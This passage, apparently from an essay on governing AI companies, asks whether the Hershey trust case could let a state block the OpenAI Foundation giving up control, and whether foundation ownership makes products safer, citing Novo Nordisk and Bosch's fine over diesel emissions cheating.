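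If the OpenAI Foundation ever tries to give up control, a state could cite Hershey to argue that the public has an interest in who controls the company, even if the directors get a good price. Courts in California and Delaware don't have to follow the Pennsylvania decision. The state would also need to act quickly, because California's agreement with OpenAI guarantees only 21 days' notice, while Fisher had about six weeks between the news and the court order.

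The case is much less useful to a state that wants to stop a model release. Fisher challenged a sale of the whole company, which takes months to arrange and is hard to undo. He didn't ask the court to decide which products Hershey should sell.

### Control of a company and the safety of its products

Industrial foundations seldom make decisions about single products. Novo Nordisk runs trials of its new drugs, and government regulators, not the Novo Nordisk Foundation, examine the results and decide whether each drug is safe enough to sell. No US law requires a similar approval for AI models, so OpenAI's committee is trying to do part of a regulator's job as well as an owner's. The committee has five part-time members, whereas a drug regulator has thousands of specialists and detailed rules on what counts as evidence.

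The studies also measure the wrong risk for this purpose, because a company with little debt and patient owners may be unlikely to go bankrupt but can still make products that hurt other people. For example, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital of the German engineering company Bosch, and a separate trust holds nearly all the votes, so no outside investor was pressing for quick profits. Bosch still supplied the engine control units, with their software, that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. In 2019 it paid a €90 million fine for failing to supervise this properly.

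One scandal doesn't show that foundation-owned companies are more careless than others. To find out whether they are more careful, researchers would have to compare product recalls, accidents and safety fines at companies with different owners. It would help even more to find cases where a foundation made its company hold back a profitable product to protect the public.
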